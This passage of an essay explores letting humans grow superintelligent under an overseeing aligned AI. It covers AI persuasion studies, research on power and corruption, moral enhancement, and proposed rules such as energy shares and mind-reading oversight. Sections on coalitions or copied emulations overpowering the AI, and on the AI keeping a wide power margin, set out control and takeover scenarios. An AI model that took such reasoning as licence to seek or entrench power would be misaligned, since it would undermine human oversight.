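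Dai replied that gut feelings are as narrowly trained as everything else in us. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Most people's instincts give little guidance on whether it is all right to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps if nobody plans to resume it, or whether it matters that identical creatures live in another copy. Never switching anything off isn't a safe answer either, since it could waste enormous resources that might do more good elsewhere. Dai accepts that reflection often goes wrong, but he sees no alternative to learning to do it better. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other.

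Philosophers have a more general reason to distrust instinct. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, describes evolutionary debunking arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that make them unreliable guides to what is good. A preference for our own relatives, for instance, would have helped our ancestors have descendants whether or not relatives really matter more than strangers. If the woman trusted all her instincts, she would keep these biases and apply them with a thousand times the power.

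Slepnev's example is still hard to dismiss, because people have committed many atrocities in the name of a theory. It is reasonable to conclude that a strong feeling of horror should be enough to stop someone from acting, but not enough to settle what is right. Growth could upset this arrangement if it improved her reasoning a thousandfold and left her instincts as they were, because she could then probably talk herself out of any feeling that stood in her way. Nobody has tested this, but people of ordinary intelligence already talk themselves out of such feelings quite often.

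One researcher who discussed this with Dai was more optimistic about reasoning, arguing that people can sometimes notice when they are in unfamiliar territory and that explicit reasoning has already taken humans into environments very different from those they evolved in. Dai agreed that the cross-checking often works well enough against other humans, though he cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as failures. He doubted that it would work against a much stronger mind.

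### What AI can already persuade people of

Researchers have begun to measure how well people resist persuasion by AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and practise for hours, and stood to win £1,000 bonuses.

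In a follow-up, the experts used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost, and managed a draw only when the researchers made the AI reply at human speed with messages of human length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came mainly from producing more information, faster. In their last experiment, which measured behaviour as well as opinions, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

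An earlier study in *Science* looked at which kinds of AI persuade best. According to *How do AI models persuade?* from Britain's AI Security Institute, the study tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that size was not the main thing that made a model persuasive, and that researchers could train very small models to persuade as well as the largest ones.

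These results support part of Dai's argument. If today's systems can shift people's opinions more than the best human debaters can, a superintelligence could presumably shift them much further. And if speed and volume explain most of the AI's advantage, an upload who ran faster than everyone else might gain much of it without becoming any wiser or more intelligent.

But the experiments don't show that anyone's values were corrupted. Giving money to a children's charity is not a moral failure, and someone who changes her mind after hearing more facts may now have a better view, if the facts are true. The conversations were also conducted entirely in writing, and changing an opinion on a political issue is a much smaller change than changing what a person fundamentally cares about. Dai worries about arguments that are persuasive but wrong, and to test that, an experiment would have to measure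 whether people ended up further from the truth.

### Does power corrupt?

Experiments can also test what people do when they are given more power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had people play games for real money in which leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. Some options benefited the whole group, while others increased the leader's own earnings but left the group with less in total. The researchers varied leaders' power by changing how many followers they had and how much choice they had over the payments.

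In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took more of the selfish options when they had more followers and when they had more choice. The second, with 240 participants, tracked leaders over time. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high natural testosterone. People who were more honest behaved better at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

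Those leaders had the same brains and presumably the same values as before, and only their opportunities had changed. The study is therefore a fair, if very small, test of what might happen to someone whose values stay the same as their mind grows more powerful. The result for honesty is discouraging because most people would start by choosing someone honest.

Other experiments are less consistent. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues asked students to write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points for themselves from a shared pool. Among those who had written about power, students who cared little about being a moral person took about 7.5 points on average, and those who cared a lot took about 5.5. The researchers concluded that power makes people act more on the character they already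 have. If that is right, growth could be safe for some people and dangerous for others.

Some of the best-known findings have also failed to replicate. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to remember having power over someone, or someone having power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. About 33% of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everybody else, compared with 12% of the second. They concluded from this and similar results that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the paper's experiments for *Many Labs 3*, with more than two thousand students at about twenty sites, and found no such effect.

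Remembering having power is a weak substitute for having it, so the failure is better evidence about that method than about the effects of power. Studies that give people actual control over money are more convincing, but the stakes are small and the participants know the game will end soon. None of the studies made anyone more intelligent. They give some reason to expect that a person's good behaviour depends partly on her limits, but almost no evidence of how she would behave with a thousand times her present power.

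One possible explanation, from a comment that Issawiki quotes, is that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power. If so, it would often break down in someone who no longer needed other people. But people are often kind to babies and animals, which can offer very little in return, though the way people treat farm animals suggests that this kindness has limits.

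### Moral improvement first?

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that making people cleverer without also making them morally better would be dangerous. Harming people is generally easier than helping them by the same amount. A driver can kill several strangers in a moment, but few of us ever get the chance to save as many. Greater intelligence would speed up science, which puts more destructive weapons within reach of more people. Even if almost everyone used their new abilities well, a few malicious people could be enough to cause what Persson and Savulescu call ultimate harm, which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They conclude that moral enhancement should come first, or at least keep pace.

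In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu argue that our morality lags behind our technology. For most of history people lived in small groups with simple tools, and they evolved to care about those close to them and about the near future. Persson and Savulescu hope that drugs or genetic changes, alongside ordinary moral education, might one day strengthen altruism and a sense of justice.

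There isn't much evidence that this would work. The hormone oxytocin once looked promising because a 2005 experiment found that a nasal spray of it made men more willing to trust a stranger with their money, though trust isn't the same as goodness. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger group of 677 men and found no overall effect.

Elizabeth Fenton (2010) objected that if we hold back cognitive enhancement, we may never make the discoveries that moral enhancement depends on. John Harris (2011) argued that a person who cannot do wrong has lost an important freedom, and that reasoning and education are better routes to moral progress.

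A secured world would change this debate considerably. The overseeing AI could research how to make people morally better, so nobody would need to become cleverer to work it out. It would also prevent a few malicious people from causing ultimate harm, which would remove the main reason for urgency until someone became powerful enough to defeat the AI. The philosophers' case would then apply again, with more force, because one malicious person would be enough to cause such harm.

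But greater altruism wouldn't solve the problem Carlsmith describes, because the two utilitarians in his example are already altruistic. A negative utilitarian might want to end all life out of compassion, and making him more compassionate would only make him more determined. A selfish man who wanted a large house and a long life might be much safer to make superintelligent. Moral enhancement would help most against cruelty and indifference, and very little against sincere disagreement about what is good.

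### Would people's values converge?

The disagreement might disappear if people thought for long enough. Yudkowsky has written that even a psychopath shares a moral frame with the rest of us if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. His readers disagree about how much agreement he expects. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes the rule Yudkowsky proposed for an extremely advanced AI, which is to do what people would want if they were "idealized", to the extent that they would want the same things. The rule therefore doesn't presuppose that they would agree about everything.

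Humans have similar bodies and brains and learn morality in similar ways, which gives some reason to expect them to agree. One reader of Carlsmith's essay also suggested that people's moral theories are mostly attempts to justify what they would do anyway. If so, a negative utilitarian who had the power to end all life might find the idea unbearable and revise his theory. People in positions of responsibility often seem to act more alike than their stated principles would suggest.

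Carlsmith calls the idea that human values would converge a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People who reason badly about the physical world eventually find out from events that they were wrong, but nothing similar corrects people whose values have become strange. If there are no moral facts, people could all reason perfectly and still end up with different values. Even if there are, someone might discover them and not care. Another reader thought that human values would end up close together compared with all possible goals. A psychopath wouldn't end up wanting paperclips, but most people still wouldn't want to live in his ideal world, and they might not even exist in it.

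No one has observed how billions of people would behave with far more powerful minds, so the claim that their values would converge is currently a guess. An overseeing AI could perhaps predict the outcome for each person, but it would take a very large risk if it let people become superintelligent because it assumed convergence.

### Limited wants and good bargains

People with different values can live together if each can have enough. One of Carlsmith's readers imagined a world in which everybody wants plenty of tasty food and doesn't care whether anyone else starves. Each person's ideal is worthless to the others, but they would all support an AI that fed everyone, because they don't need to be in control to get what they want.

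Most ordinary wants seem to be limited in this way. A family might be delighted with a house and garden and get nothing from a second galaxy. Carlsmith notes that philosophers may be too quick to assume that people's selfish wants run out and that they then act on more generous ones. He also asks why, if limited wants work for humans, nobody could build an AI with limited wants too. In a secured world, a person whose wants run out is less of a threat because she can have everything she asked for and leave the rest of the universe to others. The trouble comes from people whose goals are never satisfied, such as a classical utilitarian who values every additional galaxy as much as the last, and from people who mind what others do with their share.

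Even the classical and negative utilitarians might be able to make a deal. In the table above, the negative utilitarian prefers an empty universe to a blissful one only because the blissful one contains a little suffering. If the classical utilitarian agreed to remove that last unit of suffering, the blissful universe would score 1,000,000 by her standards and 0 by his. Since 0 is his highest possible score, he would no longer have a reason to prefer the empty universe. The futures they would each choose alone are about as different as possible, but one they could choose together is ideal for both. So people whose ideal futures differ may still be able to find one that they would all welcome.

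Bargaining fails when one party wants the thing the other most wants to prevent. A sadist, for example, has little to offer the people he wants to hurt. Bargaining can also fail when one side has nothing the other needs. If the woman could take whatever she wanted, her neighbours would have no way to hold her to an agreement, so the overseeing AI would have to enforce it.

A person may also care directly about what others want. One reader replied to Carlsmith that if her idea of a good future includes other people getting theirs, the two can't diverge, however hard she pursues her own. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith calls this kind of disposition "niceness". Someone nice who woke up as the most powerful being in an alien civilisation wouldn't kill everyone, even if the aliens cared only about making paperclips and she thought this pointless. He thinks many people already have something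 like this disposition. But if it is no stronger than their other motives, it might fail in a situation as unfamiliar as a thousandfold growth in power.

Carlsmith separates two dangers that writers often confuse. A powerful person might kill people or take what is theirs, or she might leave them in peace and use the unclaimed galaxies for something they consider worthless. He imagines a group of humans who love paperclips and gradually become dominant by entirely honest means. They never harm anybody, and everyone else has a very large backyard, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from murder. For somebody deciding whether to let a neighbour become more powerful, the danger of being killed or robbed is surely more urgent.

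### A balance of power

People have never shared a single set of values, yet most of them get along fairly well. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that every birth adds a person with somewhat different values, and that a world of eight billion people is probably better to live in than one of 800 million. Another replied that this works because people mostly care about each other a little and follow the rules when nobody is looking, and that a world made up mainly of sociopaths would be dreadful.

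Carlsmith thinks that human coexistence depends less on shared values than on never finding out what any one person would do as a superintelligent dictator. Constitutions divide power, and ordinary people can refuse to cooperate. On this view, the danger is letting one person get far ahead of the rest, and the remedy would be for many people to grow more powerful at about the same pace.

This would also make it easier for people to reason well. One reader of Carlsmith's essay said he didn't trust even his present self with unlimited power, and only knew how to make progress on moral questions among people of roughly equal standing. If the woman grew alone, only the overseeing AI could follow her arguments well enough to tell her she was wrong.

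But a balance of power doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Carlsmith observes that a world divided among many machines, each devoted to a different item of office stationery, would have no dictator and still contain almost nothing of value. People who care about good things need enough power to protect those things. A balance of power among superintelligent people would also do little to protect anyone who stayed human. A thousand superintelligent people could keep one another in check and still agree on arrangements that suited only themselves, just as rival empires have often divided up other people's countries by treaty. Those who stayed human would then depend on the overseeing AI remaining stronger than all thousand combined.

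## What rules could the aligned AI set for people who grow?

An overseeing AI that remained stronger than everyone else could let the woman enlarge her mind on certain conditions, much as a state lets people drive if they keep to the speed limit. Few writers have proposed conditions for growth. The closest arguments come from debates about crime, moral enhancement and the harm that too much help can do, so applying them to growth takes some inference.

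### Speed, size, shares and forbidden acts

A speed limit would control how fast a mind could grow. If the woman could double her mind only once a year, she would have time to get used to each change, and other people would have time to notice if she was becoming dangerous. But a speed limit wouldn't cap the size of her mind, which would be about a thousand trillion times as large after fifty doublings.

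The AI could cap a person's ability at some fraction of its own, perhaps a thousandth. That fraction would be hard to measure because intelligence has no natural unit. An IQ score ranks a person among other humans, so it can't be used to compare her with a superintelligence. The cap would also rise whenever the AI improved itself.

Resources are easier to measure. The AI could give each person a fixed share of energy and matter to use as she pleased. She could then grow only as far as her share allowed, however quickly she got there.

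A ban would apply to particular acts, such as building weapons or creating minds that suffer. The ban on creating such minds would be hard to enforce, since a person could do it secretly inside her own computers. The AI would have to inspect what she was computing, which for an upload is close to reading her thoughts, and it would need to know which computations produce suffering. But not inspecting could be much worse, because someone with enough computing power could make more beings suffer than have ever lived.

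### Half the Sun

Suppose ten billion people share half of the Sun's total output of about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the AI keeps the other half.

- The people's half is 1.9 × 10^26 watts.
- Each person's share is 1.9 × 10^16 watts.
- A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so one share could power 9.5 × 10^14 brains, or roughly 10^15.

Nine of these shares would roughly equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so people would have to keep nearly all their machinery elsewhere in the solar system.

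None of this makes anyone 10^15 times as intelligent, because intelligence does not rise in proportion to power. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, but elephants are not three times as intelligent. Computers may also need far more energy than a brain does for the same work. Fugaku, the supercomputer that simulated a mouse cortex, draws about 30 megawatts, so a share would run about 600 million of them, but nobody knows how to turn that many into a superintelligence. Two people with equal shares could have very unequal minds if one of them had a better design.

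The figure also doesn't account for people using their energy as a weapon. Every second, each share would supply as much energy as four and a half million tons of TNT. Equal shares might be fair, but without some further rule they would give ten billion people the means to cause enormous destruction.

### Rules like gravity

The AI could either announce its rules once and keep to them, or judge each case as it arose. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) argues for fixed rules, starting from the legal practice of following precedent. The usual reason for this practice is predictability, since people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how a court will rule. On this view, the law is meant to give people stable conditions in which to improve their own lives, not to make the world perfect.

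Yudkowsky worries that a much stronger mind could help people so thoroughly that their choices no longer affected what happened to them, or so reliably that they stopped trying. He imagines an AI that wants a man to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 and gives him $250. Although the gift is small, the man's work makes him no richer, because if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given him the full $1,000,000. If it had instead given him a flat $1,000,000 and left, it would have helped him much more while controlling his life less. He would have finished with $1,999,750, and every dollar he earned would have made him a dollar richer.

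The same goes for growth. If the AI raised everyone's mind to the same level each year, the woman's own studies and experiments would make no difference to how intelligent she became. Her work would make a difference if the AI instead gave everyone an equal share of energy and let them use it as they chose.

Yudkowsky suggests that the least harmful kind of help may be a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. Gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so people learn how it works and build their aeroplanes accordingly, instead of praying to it. Modern legal systems do badly by this standard, and a commenter on the essay proposes that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

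A reader doubted that the improved rules could be so simple. The improvements people want mostly concern complicated, everyday ideas, the reader argued, so applying them might take something like a mind, and people would then live under an alien intelligence they couldn't predict. The reply was that judges also reason in complicated ways, but we can predict them because we think as they do. That is less reassuring if the judge is a superintelligence, so the AI has a reason to prefer numerical rules where it can. People can work out for themselves what a speed limit or a share of energy permits, but a ban on cruelty needs interpreting.

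Another reader pointed out that a judge whose decision will bind later courts has a reason to find a good rule instead of favouring the more sympathetic party. The woman who wants to hear more in music is kind and patient, so an AI that considered only her case might well let her. If it had to give the same answer to everyone who made the same request, it would also have to consider less likeable applicants.

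A serious weakness of fixed rules is that people with enormous minds could search for loopholes that the rules' author had missed. If the AI had promised never to change its rule against dangerous growth, it would have to let people use any loophole they found. Gravity has no loopholes because, unlike such a rule, it has no purpose that anyone could defeat while obeying it.

### The God Machine

The other approach is to let people do as they like until one of them is about to do something terrible. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a computer that does this, and Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe it again in reply to a critic. The God Machine monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone is about to choose murder, torture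 or rape, or has just chosen it, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't interfere with lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only to prevent a greater evil. They use the machine to find out whether people have a good reason for disliking the idea, and don't expect anybody to build it.

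An AI that can read minds would suit people who think very fast. An upload running at a million times normal speed might go from a plan to an attack before anyone watching from outside noticed, so the AI might need to catch her as she decides to attack. She could then grow as fast and as far as she liked, provided the AI could still read her mind.

But minor wrongs may not stay minor when a superintelligence commits them. A lie told to one person is usually petty. If the woman told the same lie in ten billion private conversations, she might end up running the world. Persson and Savulescu suggest that a democratically elected assembly could regularly review borderline acts and forbid some of them if they became common. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people against their will, would be permanently forbidden, and others permanently permitted. If the assembly tried to change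 either of these lists, the machine would stop it. They point out that democracies make mistakes, and give Hitler's rise to power in 1933 as an example.

Permanent lists would give some protection against a superintelligent member who could talk the rest of the assembly into anything, but they would also make moral errors permanent. If slave owners had drawn up the lists in 1750, owning slaves might still be among the acts that nobody could forbid. Growth would also make the definitions harder to apply, because the assembly would have to decide whether deleting a copy of an upload counts as killing an innocent person, and whether the copy's prior consent matters.

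### The freedom to fall

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), published before the God Machine paper, John Harris objected to any measure that makes immoral acts impossible instead of merely wrong. He quotes Milton's God, who says in *Paradise Lost* that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God couldn't have made falling impossible and left us free. He argues that people need freedom to get from knowing what is good to doing it, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He later called the God Machine horrific and compared living under it to slavery.

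Persson and Savulescu reply with a thought experiment based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man has a device in his brain that would force him to decide rightly if he began to decide wrongly. He thinks it over and decides rightly by himself, so the device never operates. He couldn't have decided otherwise, but he had the same reasons as anybody else and seems to deserve the same praise. They also deny that the machine would enslave people or stop them learning from their mistakes. They argue that people could still learn from small wrongs, and that nothing anyone might learn from torturing a child could make up for the torture. They accept that the machine goes further than the law, since people can break a law and take the punishment, but they think the horror of the crimes justifies the difference. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments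 on both sides, quotes their view that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that people can lose something valuable even if they never try to use it. He imagines a government that secretly cancels someone's passport. She never travels and never finds out, but she is still less free than she believes. Many seriously ill people save painkillers so they can end their lives if they need to. If the God Machine secretly replaced the pills with sugar, it would take away a freedom that mattered to them, even if they all died naturally. If it erased Harris's Italian while he slept, he would lose something even if he never tried to speak it again.

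These examples are convincing, but they don't refute Frankfurt's, because a man can deserve credit for a choice he couldn't have avoided and still be worse off for having had no alternative. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that Harris values the freedom to fall because he thinks both autonomy and virtue depend on it. Frankfurt's case is a good reply about virtue and a weaker one about autonomy. But unlike the ability to commit murder, the options in Harris's examples are harmless to others. When one person could kill billions, it is hard to believe that her freedom to do so is worth the risk.

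Another problem with altering minds in secret is that nobody living under the God Machine could be sure it had never changed her mind. The abstract of *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises the related problem that people seem unable to give themselves or others deserved praise for not committing terrible acts. The overseeing AI could avoid this by blocking the act and leaving the intention alone. For instance, it could disable a weapon, and everyone would then know who had tried to fire it. That would be slower than altering the mind, and might be too slow to stop the fastest minds.

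Another objection would apply whatever rules the overseeing AI chose. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kind master who could interfere in everything the slave does but never chooses to. The slave still isn't free, because he lives at the master's mercy. Sparrow says that the God Machine dominates everyone in this way, including people who never think of committing a crime, because it could use the same techniques to control any of their desires.

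An overseeing AI able to keep the world safe would always have that much power. Clear, fixed rules would let its subjects know in advance what it would do, which would make them less like the slave. Pettit also holds that a law needn't dominate people who control it together, which is an argument for something like the elected assembly. But the assembly would have real control only if the AI obeyed it, and then everyone would have to trust the assembly's members.

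### Options the AI might withhold

Persson and Savulescu's machine protects people from each other, but the woman might also need protection from herself. In *Devil's Offers* (2008), as MinibearRex (2013) summarises it, Yudkowsky says it is dangerous to live where one failure of resolve in a lifetime can leave a person permanently addicted or with a badly edited brain.

Yudkowsky takes his example from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where no peaceful act is illegal and superintelligent machines will do almost anything an adult asks. A person who feels foolish or angry for a moment can have his memory or judgement deleted. Nobody may force a cure on him afterwards, so his friends can only watch. Yudkowsky thinks that people shouldn't have to be so strong at every moment of their lives.

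His solution is for the AI to stop offering people dangerous powers. It could let them edit their own brains but make them learn the neuroscience themselves, in the hope that anyone clever enough to do it would by then be wise enough not to do it badly. People would get less help with more dangerous acts, and for the most dangerous ones a singleton might even ban textbooks, so that people had to make the discoveries on their own. He considers it worse to hand someone a dangerous power than to let her reach it through her own growth, and he places letting people sell such powers to each other somewhere in between.

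Yudkowsky once believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people plenty of options and do as they asked. He now suspects he believed this because it was easy to defend in public. He compares wanting such options to preferring driving over flying, as some people do because they like being in control, even though driving is more dangerous. Offering people the choice might not be kind. People have good reason to distrust human officials who say this, since power corrupts officials and they are as foolish as everyone else. Yudkowsky thinks these reasons apply much less to a superintelligence that really cares about people.

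This rule is difficult to apply to growth because Yudkowsky himself thinks that people who enlarge their minds without help will probably damage them. If the AI refused to help with dangerous changes, people determined to make them anyway would have to do so alone, which is the most dangerous method. The rule would also favour those clever enough to succeed, who might not be the wisest. A ban on textbooks would work only if those who made the discovery told nobody else, so the AI would also have to control what people said.

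The AI could instead forbid the worst changes openly and help carefully with the rest. It could offer the woman a waiting period, a saved backup, or an agreement to restore her if she became addicted. She would then have some protection against a single bad decision without having to learn neuroscience. This would still be paternalism, but she would know about it, unlike Harris's patients with their sugar pills.

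Refusing to help can also be close to prohibition. If unaided humans would need ten thousand years to learn how to upload a brain, an AI that declined to do it would in effect ban uploading for everyone now alive. And many of the changes people might ask for would affect others, even if they altered only the person's own mind. If a man about to receive a share of the Sun wanted to delete his capacity for pity, his neighbours might reasonably want a say.

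### If the AI were no longer the strongest

Unlike the laws of physics, the AI's rules would hold only while the AI could enforce them. If a group of people became stronger than the AI, they could ignore its speed limits on growth, take other people's shares and repeal its bans. Any promise they had made to obey would hold only if they were honest enough to keep it.

The AI therefore has to consider what people could do together as well as alone. If it held every person to a thousandth of its own ability, and abilities simply added up, 1,001 people could overpower it. Abilities don't always add up. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who played against him over the internet and chose their moves by vote. But people who could join their minds directly might cooperate far better than those voters did, so it would be unwise for the AI to rely on groups being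 weaker than the sum of their members.

In the example of the Sun, ten billion people acting together would have exactly as much energy as the AI. The AI might still win, because it would probably have better designs and wouldn't have to hold a coalition together, but one clever invention could be enough for the people to defeat it. It could guard against this by letting people have 1% of the Sun's energy instead of half. Each person would then have 3.8 × 10^14 watts, enough to power about 19 trillion brains, and the AI would have 99 times as much energy as all of them combined. Everyone's share would be a fiftieth of what it was, but few people would notice for a very long time, except those who wanted to be the AI's equals. Some of them might call it permanent disempowerment.

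Even a 99-to-1 advantage would not guarantee the AI's safety, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness in everything the AI has to protect. The AI would also have to know about all of its rivals' resources, including hidden ones. It would therefore have reason to keep a wide margin, ban secret construction, and decide what to do about people who grow before they are nearly its equals.

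### Who grows first

Even if everybody may eventually grow, someone has to go first. How much that matters depends mainly on the speed limit. If people may double their minds once a year, someone with a ten-year head start has a mind 1,024 times as large as a beginner's. If they may grow by only 1% a year, the same head start makes her mind about 10% larger. Slow growth makes the order much less important, but at 1% a year it would take about 3,500 years to multiply a mind by 10^15.

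A limit on each person's resources would eventually let latecomers catch up. If resources doubled every year, the first person would reach the limit after about fifty years, and someone who started ten years later would reach it ten years after her. But for most of those sixty years, she would have about a thousand times his resources. She could use that time to befriend other pioneers, take the best positions and argue for rules that suited her, so having equal resources might no longer matter by the time he caught up.

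The simplest remedy is to start everyone who wants to grow on the same day, at the coordinated rate Yudkowsky suggested. If the method were too new to try on millions of people, the AI could choose the first few by lottery and hold them at a modest level until others joined them. A lottery would be fairer than selling places and would keep the first group from consisting entirely of people who badly wanted power, though it might also pick a terrible person.

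Fast growth would put pressure on anyone who wanted to wait. If a man hesitated for thirty years while his neighbours doubled their minds every year, he would end up living among people whose minds were about a billion times larger than his. He would still be free to refuse, but refusing would have very different consequences than it had on the first day.

### A crowd made of one person

An upload might copy her mind instead of enlarging it. With her share of half the Sun's power, the woman could run about 950 trillion copies of herself, each using as much power as an ordinary brain. That is nearly a hundred thousand times the original population. She would stay within her resource limit, and no copy would exceed a ceiling on intelligence.

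In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees are for their hive. An emulation that expected its copies to carry on with everything it cared about might agree to be deleted after finishing a job. The group could save a copy that had proved skilled and loyal, before its loyalties had time to change, and start each new worker from that saved state. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism. He thinks its abilities and unity could make it more likely to override human values, but its unity could also help solve problems of global coordination.

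Ordinary conspiracies often fail because someone changes sides. This would happen less in a superorganism, so the AI should probably treat a person and all her copies as a single coalition, even if they denied any connection. Shulman was writing about evolutionary pressures in a competitive economy of emulations. In a secured world the AI could remove much of that pressure, but it would need a rule about copying to stop someone from making loyal copies simply because she wanted them.

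The obvious rule is that copies divide their original's share between them. If each copy received a new share, whoever copied herself fastest could take over the solar system. Voting raises the same problem. If the elected assembly gave every copy a vote, a woman with trillions of copies would win every election, but if her copies shared one vote, trillions of conscious people would have almost no say in the laws they lived under. Children pose a milder problem. They haven't done anything to deserve a smaller share than their parents, but their births don't increase the energy available from the Sun. The AI might have to keep some energy in reserve for them, or limit how many new people anyone could create, by whatever method.

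### People who stay as they are

Some people won't want to grow at all, and they needn't be poor. Humanity now uses roughly 2,500 watts per person for everything, so someone who declined to grow could live as people do today on a tiny part of her share of the Sun's output. She might be tempted to sell the rest. If millions sold, a few buyers could end up with most of the Sun's output through legal, voluntary trades. The AI could prevent this by letting people lease their shares but never sell them. That would be paternalistic too, but it would also protect everyone from the buyers.

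A person who stayed human might worry more about whether the others would still regard her as their equal. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that they should regard her that way. He thinks moral status works like a threshold. Anyone with the capacities that make someone a person has the full status of a person, and having more of those capacities doesn't add to it. A brilliant judge has no greater right to life than a slow-witted neighbour, and by this reasoning a superintelligence wouldn't have one either. Buchanan worries more that enhanced people might fail to respect everyone else's rights.

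Agar disagrees in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong* (2013). A rock has no moral status, a mouse has some and a person has more, so he sees no reason to think the series must stop with us. We may be unable to describe what a higher status would depend on, just as a mouse can't understand what ours depends on. Most people accept animal experiments that might save human lives, and beings of higher status might similarly be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for equally great benefits to themselves. Agar concludes that we should avoid creating such beings, since people who remained ordinary would probably be worse off and nobody is wronged by never becoming one.

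Agar's series has only a few members and may already have ended. A person can be held to account and can understand that others have rights, and it isn't obvious what further ability would make someone matter more. But Buchanan can't rule out such an ability, and he would have trouble recognising it if it existed. People who stay human face much the same danger whoever is right, because those who have grown might come to believe Agar's first claim but not his second.

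The AI could make equal protection one of its permanent rules, so that no enhanced person could harm an unenhanced one, however good her argument for it seemed. An AI that served human interests in general would presumably want this rule. A value-aligned AI would be in a harder position if it became convinced that larger minds matter more, because its view of what is good would conflict with the interests of the people it was built to protect.

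### Growing in turns

To keep anyone from falling behind, Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes that a self-improving AI should improve in steps and raise humans to about its own level before each new step. At every stage it would design a test of whether humans were now roughly as intelligent as it was, and use drugs, implants or other technology to bring them up to that level. Cortese thinks that superintelligence is dangerous because one mind so greatly exceeds the others, and that if everyone became superintelligent together, each would be superintelligent only compared with their own past. He adds that many independent minds would check each other's answers better than a single mind could check its own.

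He acknowledges that humans are harder to change than AIs. An AI can rewrite its own software, whereas someone improving a brain must know both which changes to make and how to make them in living tissue. People also can't change very quickly without losing the sense of being the same person from one moment to the next. Gradual uploading might solve the first problem by turning people into software, but it wouldn't solve the second, so the whole process would have to move at a pace people could survive.

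Cortese offers his plan as an alternative to building an AI with goals that stay fixed while it improves itself. But the AI's goal of waiting for humans would itself have to stay fixed through every round of improvement. This seems to be a serious flaw in the plan as a way of making AI safe, though it matters less in a secured world, where the AI is already aligned.

Equality would be the greater problem there. If each person were as capable as the AI, any two of them might overpower it, and only a balance of power would enforce its rules. The AI could keep the alternating steps but drop the equality. It might, for instance, increase its own abilities a hundredfold, let people grow until all of them together had a hundredth of its strength, and then repeat both steps. Everyone could keep growing as long as there was energy to spare, but nobody would ever catch up with the AI.

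Either version needs a rule for people who refuse to grow. If the AI waits until everybody has reached the next level, one person who refuses can hold back the rest forever. If it enlarges her mind against her will, it violates the autonomy that Cortese himself puts among the highest human values. If it lets the others advance without her, she becomes the first person in the scheme to live among minds far greater than her own.

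## How could anyone check that a person is safe to make powerful?

Before the AI let the woman become anywhere near as powerful as itself, it would need good evidence of how she would behave once it could no longer stop her. Hardly anyone has written about how to get such evidence about a person. The closest work is about AI systems and emulated workers, and most of it was written with other problems in mind.

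### What "safe" means

A person is harmless if she doesn't injure others or take what is theirs. She is faithful if her earlier self would have approved of any change in her values. She is good if she acts well by some standard that people share. A person can easily have some of these traits and lack others, as four invented people show.

| Person, after growing | Harmless? | Faithful? | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
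| A devoted mother who loses interest in her family and studies number theory alone | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| A man who always wanted to rule his neighbours, and now does | No | Yes | No |
| A slave owner of 1750 who comes to hate slavery and frees every slave by force | No | No | Yes, by present standards |
| A collector who turns his share of the solar system into teapots | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

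An AI that checked only for harmlessness would approve the mother, though her earlier self would have been horrified, and one that checked only for fidelity would approve the would-be ruler. Checking for goodness requires a standard, and a committee in 1750 would probably have failed the slave owner for the change we admire. An AI whose idea of goodness was slightly wrong would tend to fail people who disagreed with it, including anyone who wanted to grow to check its work.

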